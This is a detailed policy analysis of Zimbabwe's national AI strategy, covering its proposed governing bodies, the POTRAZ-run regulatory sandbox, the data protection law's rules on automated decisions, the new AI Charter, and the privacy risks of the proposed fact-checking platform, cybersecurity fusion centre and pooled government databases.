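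A mix-up of names seems more likely than both versions being true. MISA's outline of the structure leaves out the National AI Council, and a body with the President as chair and a ministry as secretariat is roughly what one would expect a national council to be. The body that MISA calls the Steering Committee might then be the regulator. Both versions could be true if the President chaired a board whose staff worked at POTRAZ, but ITWeb Africa has the Committee reporting to POTRAZ, so a head of state would oddly be reporting to a telecoms regulator. The mix-up is only a guess, and the conflict will stand until the government publishes the Committee's terms of reference.

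Officials were finalising those terms in June 2026, Chuma reported for the state broadcaster in *National AI Charter set for rollout as Government accelerates digital transformation*. Mavetera said then that the government would appoint the Committee "in the near future".

Ministries would be more likely to obey the regulator if the President chaired it. But ministries and the police are also likely to be among the largest users of AI, and the President, who is in charge of them, would be judging their systems. MISA wants parliamentary oversight and public participation in appointments to the broadcasting regulator. The same procedure would suit this Committee, whichever body hosts it.

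### How a project would win approval

POTRAZ's planned phone line for farmers is a useful test of the structure. The government has assigned roles without publishing a procedure, so the order of these steps is an inference from the roles:

1. A working group with knowledge of farming writes the case for the phone line. It sets out which farmers and languages to start with, what the service would cost and who would check the advice.
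2. The Implementation Office looks for overlap with other projects, finds out whether Project Pangolin can supply rainfall and soil data, and chooses the indicators.
3. The Council decides whether the phone line is a national priority.
4. The Digital Regulatory Committee judges the risks, such as a wrong pesticide dose or a leak of callers' details.
5. Once the Treasury or a partner has paid and the service is running, the Implementation Office collects the results and the Council considers them at its annual review.

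The third step is the least certain, because "strategic direction" may not include approving individual projects. If each of twelve sectors submitted three projects a year, a Council that met every quarter would have to consider nine at each meeting. It would do better to approve a short list of priorities once a year, vote only on projects above a published cost limit, and leave the rest to the Implementation Office.

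It is also unclear what happens if the Council wants a project and the Committee objects. The Committee needs the power to stop an unsafe service, or at least to publish its objection. Otherwise, the fourth step is only advice. If one person chaired both bodies, an objection would probably never become public.

For now, the ICT ministry and POTRAZ make such decisions themselves. *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (Whitehead, 4 December 2026) reports that every ministry must name an AI liaison officer and draw up an implementation plan. Those officers could do much of the working groups' job, but they will need an Implementation Office to report to.

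### The Innovation Crucible

POTRAZ would run the Innovation Crucible, the strategy's regulatory sandbox, starting with the group of five to seven financial technology and telecoms start-ups.

Tashinga Magaya traces the popularity of sandboxes to a 2016 framework from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator admitted firms in groups, and each firm had to show that its product was new, would benefit customers and was ready to test. Tests usually lasted about six months and involved a limited number of customers. Zimbabwe does not appear to have published its own rules for admitting firms or running tests.

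Suppose a start-up applies to the sandbox with a product that uses mobile money records to decide who gets a small loan. Its application should explain why it cannot test the product under the ordinary rules, what data it would use and how much a customer could lose. POTRAZ would also need to publish how it chooses between applicants, since a place in the sandbox may help a firm attract investors.

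The next stage is to decide which rules to relax. POTRAZ licenses telecoms firms, so it may be able to offer them lighter conditions for a few months. It can't excuse a lender from financial rules, which are the responsibility of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe. The Reserve Bank set up its own fintech sandbox in 2021, so a start-up could pass through one sandbox and still need the other unless the two regulators accept a joint application. Neither regulator should relax the duty to keep customers' data safe, because the customers have not agreed to take that risk for the firm's benefit.

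During the test, POTRAZ would need regular figures on refusals, errors and complaints, and the power to stop the test. A test with 500 borrowers can expose a broken product, but it cannot show whether the software treats rural borrowers fairly. If 10% of the 500 fail to repay, the firm has 50 defaults to learn from. If 100 of the borrowers live in rural areas and 10 of them default, the true rural default rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

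When the test ends, the firm should either move to full regulation by a fixed date or close the service and settle what happens to its customers' loans and data. Staying in the sandbox indefinitely would give it a lasting advantage over competitors that follow all the rules. POTRAZ should publish the results, including failures, because much of a sandbox's value is in what the regulator learns.

The Habari Network considers the sandbox the most credible part of the strategy, arguing that governments can learn alongside entrepreneurs before they write laws. It points to Rwanda and Kenya, which used similar schemes for financial technology. The first group of participants is small enough for a new team to supervise properly. But POTRAZ would learn mainly about loans and phone networks from it, and almost nothing about clinics or farms, where, according to the strategy, some of its largest benefits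 should come.

### Too many jobs for POTRAZ

POTRAZ is already the telecoms regulator and the data protection authority. Tashinga Magaya warns that running the sandbox as well could create a "super-regulator", a concern that MISA Zimbabwe and other civil society groups raised in 2021 while the data protection law was being passed. Hosting the Digital Regulatory Committee would concentrate regulatory power in POTRAZ even further.

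The farmers' phone line shows why this is a problem. POTRAZ planned the service and regulates the networks that would carry it. It would also have to investigate any misuse of callers' data, and it would house the committee judging the software. An official who found a serious fault would be embarrassing colleagues. A telecoms firm in the sandbox would create a milder conflict, because POTRAZ would have chosen the firm and would want its own scheme to succeed.

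The case for using POTRAZ is mostly practical. POTRAZ has offices, technical staff and income from the operators it licenses, whereas the ICT ministry could hardly pay for a new regulator out of its present budget. Many complaints about AI will also involve personal data. If an automated system refused someone a loan, they could take their complaint to one office instead of being passed between two regulators.

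That argument is strong for the next few years, but it assumes that POTRAZ can do its existing work well. Magaya found few publicly visible cases of POTRAZ enforcing the data protection law. Magaya would accept either a dedicated AI function or separate units inside POTRAZ with their own mandates and protected budgets. Separate units are the better choice for now because they can start sooner. They would need an outside body to hear appeals, and POTRAZ should hand the farmers' phone line to the agriculture ministry before regulating it.

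### Two timetables

Published accounts divide the strategy into phases in two ways. Tashinga Magaya lists three phases that follow calendar years: Foundation Building, Scaling Core Applications, and Ecosystem Maturation and Leadership. iAfrica describes a foundation sprint in the first 100 days of 2026, an 18-month build phase and a scaling phase to 2030. The exact dates below assume that each phase in iAfrica's version begins when the previous one ends.

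| Period | Calendar phases | Sprint timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Foundation | – |
| 1 January to 10 April 2026 | Foundation | 100-day sprint |
| April to December 2026 | Foundation | Build |
| January to October 2027 | Scaling | Build |
| October 2027 to the end of 2028 | Scaling | Scaling |
| 2029 and 2030 | Maturation and leadership | Scaling |

The sprint timetable and the broader calendar phases are fairly consistent if the timetable is a working plan within the phases. They disagree only about roughly the first nine months of 2027. Under the calendar phases, the government would be expanding AI services by then, but under the sprint timetable it would still be building the infrastructure those services need. The sprint timetable is more realistic, and it is close to Mavetera's promise to start all five flagship initiatives within 18 months. The calendar phases are still the right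 measure for anything due by the end of 2026.

The sprint makes little sense with these dates, because President Mnangagwa launched the strategy on 13 March, the 72nd day of the year, which left four weeks to finish the foundations. Counted from the launch, the sprint would end on 21 June and the build phase in December 2027.

The Habari Network praises the sprint as a way to force officials to choose what comes first. A short deadline can do that only if people know what officials have to finish, and the article names no specific task. Kazunga found the strategy thin on both financing and the order of its rollout.

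### Indicators, a dashboard and annual reviews

The OECD entry describes a monitoring framework in which the Implementation Office would track indicators against targets, report regularly and publish the results on public dashboards, while the Council would oversee an annual review. The government's national contact point added the entry in April 2026 and answered "Yes" when asked whether a monitoring mechanism exists. Tashinga Magaya, writing about a month later, found no public dashboard and recommended a simple one with quarterly updates, but there has been no sign of one since.

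Several of the known targets could serve as indicators. Most count things the government sets up or hands out, such as university centres, certificates and places in the sandbox. These are easy to count, but they can all rise without anyone being better off. The maize yield target is more useful because it measures a result, but assessing it requires a controlled trial, which a dashboard cannot replace.

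A useful dashboard would show each target's starting figure, its latest figure with the date, the office responsible and the money released so far. It should also keep the original deadline visible after officials change it. For example, AI teaching in primary schools was due by the end of 2026, but Mavetera now speaks of starting in 2027. A dashboard with only the new date would show the work as on schedule.

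The larger weakness is that the Implementation Office would both run the projects and report on them. The Council is supposed to check this work in its annual review, but it would depend on the office's figures and share responsibility for the plan. The Auditor-General, who already reports to Parliament, could test a few of the figures each year, which would cost much less than another new body. The first review should come in early 2027, whether the year runs from January or from the launch, so the government has only a few months to appoint a Council to oversee it.

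### Progress after three months and by the end of 2026

On 3 July, the Zimbabwe Independent published an assessment under a headline about progress three months on. Tendai (2026), in *Zim AI strategy*, identifies the five flagship initiatives as the commitments beneath the "policy language", and they are a fair basis for judging the government. By 3 July, only the AI Grand Challenge had clearly begun.

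Mavetera had given a more favourable account a few weeks earlier. According to Chuma, she told a breakfast meeting in Harare that there had been significant progress, and called the completion of the National Artificial Intelligence Charter (the AI Charter), a set of ethical rules for AI, a key milestone. She expected it to launch within two weeks. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2026) reported that Cabinet approved it about five months later, in November.

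Only some of the items below have a firm deadline. The date for the sandbox is Tashinga Magaya's view of what was realistic.

| Item | Expected | Confirmed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-day sprint | 10 April 2026 | No published results |
| AI Charter | Launch by about the end of June | Cabinet approval in November |
| First AI Grand Challenge | 2026, as an annual event | Held, with 16 winners but no known food-security winner |
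| Digital Regulatory Committee | "Near future", as of June | No known appointments |
| Innovation Crucible | End of 2026 | No known firms admitted |
| AI literacy in primary schools | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Public dashboard | No date | No sign of one |

The competition is the success with the strongest evidence, and an existing body, POTRAZ, organised it. The items that depend on new institutions have moved much more slowly. Some appointments may have gone unannounced, but a regulator can do little if people do not know it exists.

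Magaya expected the Council and the Implementation Office to be working by 2030, "even if modest in size", but thought the Digital Regulatory Committee was unlikely to be fully established by then. The Implementation Office should come first, because a director and a handful of staff could start publishing figures within months, and the new liaison officers would have someone to send their plans to.

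## What existing law and the AI Charter can enforce

Citizens who think an AI system has treated them unfairly cannot sue under the strategy, and regulators cannot use it to fine a company, as Tashinga Magaya explains in Business Times. Sections 116 and 117 of Zimbabwe's Constitution give law-making power to the legislature, which consists of Parliament and the President. Cabinet, which approved the strategy, belongs to the executive. It can set the government's goals, but it cannot impose a duty on a bank or give the bank's customers a right.

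The strategy has authority within government. MISA Zimbabwe describes this authority as political and administrative, and warns that the government will use the strategy to justify later laws, regulations and new bodies. Vague wording in the strategy could therefore reappear in a statute, where it would bind everyone.

### Acting without a new law

Magaya argues mainly that the proposed Digital Regulatory Committee cannot regulate AI until Parliament passes an Act to establish it. A regulator needs the power to demand documents, stop a service and punish a firm that refuses to cooperate. Only legislation can give the Committee these powers over private companies, so a company could safely ignore its orders today.

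The argument is right about the Committee, but the government can do a good deal without one. Section 110 of the Constitution makes Cabinet responsible for directing the operations of government. A minister needs no Bill to forbid staff to paste patient records into a chatbot, or to discipline those who do. A ministry can also write conditions into its software contracts, such as an independent test for errors, and sue suppliers that break them. These conditions bind private firms only if they sell to the state.

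Existing regulators have powers over the rest. If the Committee sits inside POTRAZ, it could study AI systems and advise while POTRAZ took the formal decisions. The Reserve Bank could do something similar for banks. But section 6 of the Data Protection Act bars anyone from directing or controlling POTRAZ in its lawful data protection work, so the Committee could advise POTRAZ but not give it orders. That would hold even if the President chaired the Committee, as MISA believes.

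Magaya's argument is strongest for AI that uses no personal data. Suppose a private company's farming app recommends the wrong pesticide dose and hundreds of farmers lose their crops. POTRAZ may have no misuse of personal data to investigate, and the Committee could not order the company to switch the app off. The farmers would have to rely on consumer law or sue for damages after the loss.

### Duties under the Data Protection Act

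The main law that applies to AI today is the Parliament of Zimbabwe's *Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2021), in force since 11 March 2022. Its data protection rules don't mention AI, but they cover any processing of personal data "wholly or partly by automated means". They apply to data controllers, meaning those who decide why and how to process the data. Controllers include public bodies such as ministries as well as businesses such as banks.

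| Duty | Section | Meaning for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the stated purpose | 9 | A phone company cannot freely reuse payment records to train a credit model |
| Get written consent for sensitive data | 11 | The consent form must cover the data that the model uses |
| Process data lawfully, fairly and openly | 13 | Secret scoring is hard to defend |
| Report security breaches within 24 hours | 19 | This includes leaks from training data |
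| Notify POTRAZ before automated processing | 20 | POTRAZ should hear about the system before it starts |
| Be able to prove compliance | 24 | The controller needs records of how it uses the data |

The Act defines sensitive data very broadly. It includes a person's age, gender, marital status, health, and financial and employment history, so almost any model that assesses borrowers or job applicants will use some. The duty to get written consent has exceptions, including for employment law, national security laws and scientific research. The research exception should help universities that want to train models on real records, although POTRAZ may set conditions.

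Section 22 comes closest to requiring a licence for risky AI systems. POTRAZ must identify the kinds of processing that threaten people's fundamental rights and require its specific authorisation for them. If it listed credit scoring, a bank would need permission to use credit-scoring software. POTRAZ may also inspect security measures before risky processing begins.

A careless cross-reference in section 22 could hinder enforcement. The section makes authorisation depend on a notification under sections 15 and 16, which cover what a controller tells the public. The rules on notifying POTRAZ are in sections 20 and 21. A judge would probably see what Parliament meant, but a bank's lawyers could use the error to delay a case.

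### Decisions made by software alone

Section 25 is the most important provision for AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person consented to such a decision or if the decision is based on "a provision established by law".

These exceptions are wide, and section 25 attaches no safeguards to them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who has agreed to an automated decision can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Section 25 gives no such rights to a Zimbabwean who consents. The government's memorandum to the 2019 Bill said the clause covered "the measure of recourse" available to the person, but the section Parliament enacted contains none. MISA wants the law to include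 a right to meaningful human review.

The word "solely" causes a further difficulty, because a company could have a clerk approve every score without reading the file. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's top court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. That ruling does not bind a Zimbabwean judge, but it would be natural to cite, since Mutiro, a legal scholar, calls European-style legislation the bedrock of Zimbabwe's Act.

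Children have stronger protection. According to *Data Protection in Zimbabwe*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, data controllers should avoid using children's data in automated decisions that affect their rights. They must also regularly assess the privacy risks to children. A school that used software to choose pupils for a scholarship would have to consider both rules.

### Penalties, licences and enforcement

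A controller who breaches section 11, 13, 18(4), 24 or 28 of the Act faces up to seven years in prison, a fine of up to level 11 on the national scale, or both. Section 25 is not on this list. A prosecutor could try to prosecute a breach of section 25 under section 24, which obliges controllers to take all necessary measures to comply with the Act, and that should include respecting the right in section 25. This case would be harder to win than one for a plain breach of a listed section.

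The Act does not let POTRAZ impose a fine itself, so punishing a company requires a criminal conviction. Prosecution suits someone who sells medical records, but a modest administrative fine would be far more useful against a bank that answers its customers too slowly.

The ICT minister added practical rules through Statutory Instrument 155 of 2024, made under section 32 of the Act. According to a legal article on allAfrica, the instrument was gazetted on 13 September 2024 and includes provisions on licensing controllers, their obligations and the appointment of data protection officers. Organisations had until 12 December 2024 to appoint these officers, who must check compliance independently, deal with requests from the public and work with POTRAZ. ChimwaMurombe Legal Practice's *Data Protection Obligations in Zimbabwe* treats both the licence and the officer as legal requirements.

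The licences give POTRAZ a list of organisations that hold personal data, which is a sensible place to start looking for those that use AI. POTRAZ could ask each licensed bank, insurer and phone company which decisions it leaves entirely to software. This would cost little and would test Magaya's claim that many organisations fall under the rules on automated decisions without knowing it.

Magaya saw few enforcement cases in the Act's first four years. Some cases may have ended privately, which would help explain the low number, but customers and other companies can't learn from cases they never hear about. Even basic knowledge of the Act is patchy, and Magaya has seen several commentators cite the wrong chapter number for it. Mutiro offers a deeper explanation, arguing that the government intended the Act more for cybersecurity than for privacy.

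Magaya thinks the most important missing document is a comparison of the Act with the strategy. In it, the ICT ministry and POTRAZ would show what companies using AI must already do and what a new law would need to add. This is good advice, and the two bodies could publish the comparison within months.

### What the AI Charter adds

The Zimbabwe Mail reported on 17 November 2026 that Cabinet had approved the AI Charter. Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*, which relies on the Herald, reports that the charter combines ethical rules with oversight mechanisms and a complaints process. *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as the ethical framework for carrying out the strategy.

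The information minister, Zhemu Soda, said the Charter introduces binding commitments to keep AI human-centric, transparent and inclusive. The strategy's eight principles already include those aims, so the oversight and the complaints process are the more useful additions. The government does not appear to have published the Charter's text, and it is unclear who hears complaints, how quickly they must answer, and whether they can order anyone to change a decision. The Digital Regulatory Committee would be an obvious choice to hear complaints, but it has no known members.

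The first practical step is the order, which Whitehead reported on 4 December, for every ministry and agency to have an AI liaison officer and an implementation plan. The government needs no new law for this because it is instructing its own staff.

The plans would be most useful if each began with a list of the AI systems already in use, the decisions they affect and the official who can overrule them. Without this list, citizens may not know they have anything to complain about. Agencies should not give the liaison job to their data protection officer, though small ones may be tempted to. Someone whose task is to bring in AI should not also be the independent check on how it uses people's data.

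### Whom the commitments could bind

Without a statute, Soda's "binding commitments" can bind civil servants as instructions from their employer. An official who ignores them risks a reprimand or a lost promotion, and a minister risks the President's displeasure. These pressures work only if senior officials want them to, and a citizen harmed by an official's decision has no control over them.

The courts might still give a citizen some help in a dispute with a public body. Section 68 of the Constitution gives people a right to fair administrative conduct, and to prompt written reasons when that conduct harms their rights, interests or legitimate expectations. If a ministry publicly promised that a human would review every automated refusal of a welfare payment, an applicant could argue that the promise created a legitimate expectation. The outcome would be uncertain, but the Charter would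 at least be relevant evidence.

The Charter binds a private company, such as a bank, only if the company agrees to it, perhaps by signing up or by accepting it as a term in a government contract. Section 30 of the Data Protection Act lets POTRAZ approve codes of conduct for controllers, so a bankers' association could submit a code based on the Charter. Breaking an approved code would still not be an offence under section 33, although it might help show that a bank had acted unfairly.

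Business groups are also writing their own rules. The Institute of Directors Zimbabwe planned to release a draft AI governance framework for consultation in the third quarter of 2026 (Mupezeni, 2026, *Directors' institute develops AI governance framework*). A voluntary code can improve the behaviour of companies that already care about their reputation, but it will do little to change how a small, little-known lender behaves.

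### If a bank's software refuses a loan

Suppose a market trader in Mutare applies to a bank for a $2,000 loan. The bank's software checks her age, mobile money records and past loans, and rejects her application within seconds. Her file wrongly shows an unpaid loan of $80.

She should start by writing to the bank's data protection officer. Section 14 of the Data Protection Act lets her find out what the bank uses her data for, see her records and have the false entry corrected. She can also ask whether a person took part in the decision. If nobody did, section 25 should protect her unless one of its exceptions applies. The bank will probably point to the form she signed, since no ordinary lending rule requires it to leave the decision to software.

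The Act defines consent as specific, informed and freely given. A separate sentence saying that software alone would decide, with a box for her to tick or leave blank, might meet that test, but a line on the ninth page of the terms probably would not. She could also argue that her consent was not freely given if the bank would not consider her application without it, and a court could go either way.

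| What she might demand | Data Protection Act | Strategy | AI Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to her data | Yes | No right, only a principle of transparency | Unclear |
| Correction of the $80 entry | Yes | No | Unclear |
| The reason for the refusal | No explicit right | No | Unclear |
| A decision by a person | Yes, unless an exception applies | No | Unclear |
| An investigation | Yes, by POTRAZ | No | Perhaps, if the complaints process covers banks |
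| Compensation | Not under the Act's data protection rules | No | Unclear |
| The loan | No | No | No |

If the bank refuses to cooperate, she can complain to POTRAZ, which can investigate and request documents. The Act sets no deadline for an answer. She can appeal POTRAZ's decision to the Administrative Court, but for a $2,000 loan the legal costs could easily exceed what she stands to gain.

Her biggest problem is that she has no clear right to know why the bank refused her. She may get the false entry removed and apply again, only to be refused because of her age or because the software marks down irregular income. If a government department had refused her a grant, she could demand written reasons under section 68. The Reserve Bank could solve much of this problem by requiring lenders to give the main reasons for every refusal.

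### Risk tiers in Europe and Zimbabwe

The strategy takes a risk-based approach, which MISA traces to the EU's AI Act. This means regulating each use of AI according to how much damage it could do, whatever the technique. For example, image recognition software needs few rules when it is used to spot diseased maize, but many more when the police use it to identify people in a crowd.

The EU's law has four tiers, plus separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which have applied since August 2025.

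| EU tier | Example | EU rule | Applies from | Nearest rule in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | A ban | February 2025 | No ban specific to AI |
| High risk | Credit scoring, screening of job applicants | Risk controls, records, human oversight | December 2027 | POTRAZ authorisation, if it lists the use |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 for most duties | General duty to process personal data openly |
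| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties | – | Ordinary data protection rules |

In a later version of the Business Times review, Magaya notes that the high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to delay many of them. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission had proposed a start date of August 2028. The most serious breaches of the EU law carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

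Zimbabwe's strategy does not do the hard work of turning its approach into legal risk tiers. Before buying software, a lender needs to know whether the product counts as high risk and, if so, what the lender must do. *AI strategy*, an opinion article in The Herald, proposes bans on mass surveillance and covert social scoring, strict checks on biometric identification and health diagnosis, and light rules for spam filters and simple translation. The list is reasonable but leaves out credit and hiring, where Zimbabweans may encounter automated decisions sooner.

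Zimbabwe could start by regulating three high-risk uses, such as credit, hiring and medical diagnosis, and leave everything else to existing law until POTRAZ has some experience. Copying all 113 articles of the EU AI Act would be a bad idea, because the EU had enforced the GDPR for about six years before the Act entered into force and still could not keep to its own timetable.

### Prospects for an AI law

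As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have put an AI Bill before Parliament or given a date for one. At the launch, President Mnangagwa spoke of setting legal parameters for AI, ITWeb Africa reported, but he may have meant the strategy's own rules. About two months later, Magaya asked for a draft AI Act within 12 to 18 months, or by about November 2027.

Meeting that date would not produce a working regulator quickly. The EU took about four and a half years to get from its first policy paper to a law in force. At that pace, Zimbabwe, starting from the strategy's launch, would have a law in force in about September 2030. Zimbabwe has moved faster before: its 2019 data protection Bill became an Act in December 2021. But the licensing regulations took until September 2024, and a similar pace for AI would put the detailed rules well after the strategy ends.

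In *Why high-risk AI must underpin Zimbabwe's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, Sagomba argues that the government should follow the strategy with a national policy built around high-risk AI. A policy could settle which uses count as high risk, but Cabinet would presumably approve it as it did the strategy, and it would have the same legal weakness. Wanyama comes closer to addressing what is missing by asking for legal safeguards and oversight institutions.

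Regulations under the Data Protection Act would help the trader in Mutare years sooner than a new Act. Section 32 allows the ICT minister, in consultation with POTRAZ, to make regulations on how people exercise their right under section 25. These could set out how to request a human decision, how soon the company must reply and what records it must keep. Parliament would still have to pass an Act to create a general AI regulator or cover software that uses no personal data.

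### Turning Ubuntu into rules

iAfrica reports that the strategy's governance pillar would require AI systems to serve the aims of Ubuntu. Nobody can enforce that as it stands, because a bank could claim that its software serves the community by keeping bad loans down, and a refused customer could claim the opposite. In the later version of the Business Times review, Magaya asks what the "Ubuntu remedy" would be when an algorithm turns someone down, and suggests a statutory right to an explanation. Every institution using AI would also have to name the people responsible for giving one.

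Requiring a person to explain a refusal fits Ubuntu quite well, since a refusal that no person will explain fails to treat the applicant as someone in a relationship. The law could require a named employee to give the main reasons within ten working days, in a language the applicant understands. POTRAZ could test compliance by sending trained volunteers to apply for small loans and counting how many of those refused received a reason they could repeat in their own words.

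The tradition's concern for the community suggests a check on how the software treats different groups. Suppose 4% of a bank's approved rural borrowers default, compared with 8% of its approved urban borrowers. The software is probably holding rural applicants to a higher standard and refusing some it would have accepted in town. With about 550 loans in each group, the bank would detect a difference of that size four times out of five. Average default rates can mislead, so the bank should also compare borrowers who were only just approved.

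Ubuntu also emphasizes repairing relations after a wrong. If the $80 entry was false, the bank should reconsider the loan without requiring a new application and send the correction to any other lender that received the error. POTRAZ could check this by counting how many corrected files led to a new decision within 30 days.

These rules need careful wording because officials could also invoke Ubuntu against the individual by telling a refused applicant to accept a system that benefits everyone else. A personal right to reasons for a decision leaves less room for that argument than a general instruction to respect Ubuntu.

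## Risks to privacy and free expression

Zimbabwe's rights groups worry more about the state than about banks. In June 2026 MISA Zimbabwe singled out three proposals: a platform to check whether news is true, a centre to monitor computer networks for attacks, and the pooling of government databases. It described the platform and the centre as proposals, not working systems. Its analysis is the main public source on these two, and as a critic it may have left out details that the strategy contains.

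### The National Reality Check Platform

The strategy proposes an AI-powered National Reality Check Platform to verify claims in the media and in government communications. According to MISA Zimbabwe, the strategy does not specify who would run the platform, what criteria they would use or what safeguards would apply.

The platform would address a problem that has already arisen in Zimbabwe. *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Zimbabwe* (Msonza, 2025), the country study for CIPESA, describes two fakes from around the 2023 election. One used edited audio to suggest that the opposition leader Nelson Chamisa wanted to reverse land reform, and the other appeared to show President Mnangagwa conceding defeat. The Zimbabwe Independent's *Tackling misinformation, disinformation in the age of AI* quotes a speaker named Ndlovu as saying that on election day there may be only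 24 hours to debunk a false claim.

Automated checking usually starts with software that picks out statements it can test, such as those giving a price or a date. The software then searches a store of trusted documents for evidence, compares the evidence with the statement and suggests a rating. A person may review that rating before publication, or only after someone complains.

The result depends heavily on which documents count as trusted. Suppose a newspaper reports that a ministry paid $3 million for computers worth $1 million, but the ministry's accounts show an ordinary purchase and its press office denies the story. Software that relies on official records would rate the story false, even if the reporter has a leaked invoice. Investigative reporting often reveals things that no official record confirms, so the platform would often need to rate stories "unconfirmed".

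Msonza reports that civil society groups and media scholars have seen automated tools wrongly flag Shona and Ndebele slang, humour and political satire.

Bulawayo24 reports that Zhemu Soda, the information minister, wants the state, the media industry and professional bodies to set and enforce online standards jointly. The government would be a poor judge of stories about itself, so joint control would be better than ministry control. But officials would still help decide cases about their own conduct.

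Zimbabwe has independent fact-checkers, including ZimFact and CITE's FactCheckZW. During the last election period, they exposed a forged White House letter congratulating Mnangagwa. But they also struggle to be trusted. Ndlovu said that fact-checkers are called opposition supporters when they check the ruling party's claims, and ruling-party supporters when they check the opposition's. A state platform would probably face the same suspicion. According to UNDP, a similar service in Zambia combines AI monitoring with human checks and works through a coalition of media, civil society, government bodies and online platforms. The Zimbabwean government could pay for shared search tools and leave the ratings to several independent groups.

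### What a "false" rating could do to a story

The consequences of a rating matter as much as its accuracy.

| Response to a "false" rating | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Publish a note with the evidence | Readers can compare the two accounts |
| Ask social media companies to limit its spread | The story stays online but fewer people see it |
| Order its removal | Readers lose access to it |
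| Send the rating to the police | The reporter may face prosecution |

According to Msonza, social media platforms already attach a notice to posts that partners such as AFP Fact Check rate false, and show those posts to fewer people. The government is not involved in this process, and its own ratings would have the same effect only if the companies chose to accept them.

The fourth is the most worrying because of section 164C, which the Data Protection Act added to the Criminal Law Code. This section makes it a crime to use a computer to spread false information about an identifiable person, knowing that it is false and intending to cause psychological or economic harm. The maximum prison sentence is five years. An honest mistake is therefore not an offence, but an editor who left a story online after an official "false" rating would find it harder to convince a court that she believed it.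 The rating could also give the police a reason to arrest her long before a court looked at the evidence.

MISA Zimbabwe writes that the authorities have used section 164C against journalists, but names no cases. In August 2022, police charged NewsDay's editor, Wisdom Mdzungairi, and a reporter, Desmond Chingarande, under it over a story about a cemetery business. In 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down an older offence of publishing false statements about state institutions. Section 164C is narrower, so it would probably be harder to overturn.

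Repealing it would not be enough to protect critics, because the police have other charges available. In 2025 the journalist Faith Zaba was charged with insulting the President over a satirical column and spent days in jail before getting bail on strict conditions (Kekana, *Media freedom is on trial in Zim*, 2026). In June 2026 a man from Chiredzi criticised Mnangagwa and the businessman Wicknell Chivayo in a viral video, and then spent at least two nights in custody on an allegation of inciting public violence (allAfrica, *Outcry As Chiredzi Man Spends Second Night in Prison*, 2026). *ZIM Authorities in Fresh Facebook-Related Arrest*, written by Chibwe for Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights, links another arrest to a crackdown on opponents of a constitutional amendment.

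None of these arrests required AI. A system that scanned posts for suspect claims would let officials find many more people to arrest.

### The AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre

The strategy also proposes an AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre to detect and respond to threats in real time. Fusion centres combine information from several organisations, so that an attack on one bank can serve as a warning to the rest. The software learns what normal activity looks like, flags unusual activity and may automatically block a connection or lock an account.

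If someone stole a tax official's password and copied 50,000 files to a foreign server at three in the morning, the centre could detect this from the login time, the device, the amount of data and its destination, without needing to read anyone's email.

Other threats would give it reasons to collect more.

| Records collected | Threat they help detect | What they reveal about people |
|---|---|---|
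| Logins to government systems | Stolen passwords, mass copying of files | When officials work and what they open |
| Sources and destinations of internet traffic | Infected devices, attacks that overload a website | Many of the services a household uses |
| Phone call and text records | One SIM card contacting thousands of victims | Who talks to whom, including journalists' sources |
| Contents of messages | Links to fake bank pages | Private conversations and political views |

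The last row applies only in part to WhatsApp, because encryption prevents a phone company from reading messages as they pass through its network. The company can still see that a phone is using WhatsApp.

An analyst at the centre could use the same database to find which phones contacted a known criminal server, which defends the network, or to find whom a particular journalist called last week, which is surveillance. The centre therefore needs rules about who may search the data and for what purpose, as well as about what it may collect.

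MISA Zimbabwe found no explicit limits on what the Fusion Centre may collect, how long it may keep records or how it may use them. It also found no way for people to challenge the centre's decisions. If the software cut off a trader's phone by mistake, she might not know whom to ask.

The choice of host matters especially because Zimbabwe already has a Cybersecurity and Monitoring Centre in the Office of the President, through which the state intercepts communications. Under the Interception of Communications Act of 2007, a minister issues the warrants without needing a judge's prior approval. If the new centre shared its records with the monitoring centre, data that banks and phone companies had supplied to stop fraud could be used in political investigations.

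The government has also interfered with whole networks. Msonza lists a nationwide internet shutdown in January 2019 and a slowdown during an opposition rally in February 2022. MISA Zimbabwe adds that people may censor themselves merely because they think someone is watching. This effect is hard to measure, but when a source stays silent for that reason, the public loses the information even if no official ever looks at the data collected on that person.

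Some of the missing rules may be in the separate National Cyber Security Strategy. allAfrica's *New Cybersecurity Strategy to Boost Zimbabwe's Digital Resilience* (2025) reports that the ICT ministry had completed it by 15 October 2025, a day after the announcement that Cabinet had approved the AI strategy. The cyber security strategy would be a sensible place for limits on the Fusion Centre, but limits binding the President's office would need an Act of Parliament.

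### Pooled databases and biometric records

Project Pangolin would gather public data for AI developers and ministries. MISA Zimbabwe fears "mission creep", in which officials collect data for one purpose and later use it for another. It also infers from the emphasis on integrated systems that the strategy will increase the use of biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Sagomba does not mention fingerprints in describing the platform.

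The government has reused personal data before. During the pandemic, officials described a "sophisticated algorithm" that used bank and mobile-wallet data to choose who would receive relief payments. One of Msonza's interviewees complained that the datasets and criteria were unclear. The aim of helping poor households quickly was good, but people had not opened mobile-money accounts to have their poverty assessed, and those who were passed over had little basis for an appeal.

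Sagomba argues that the platform would protect privacy by keeping Zimbabwean data under Zimbabwean control. That would help keep the data from foreign companies and courts, but it would not stop a local official from looking up a neighbour's clinic record or a police unit from obtaining a list of patients.

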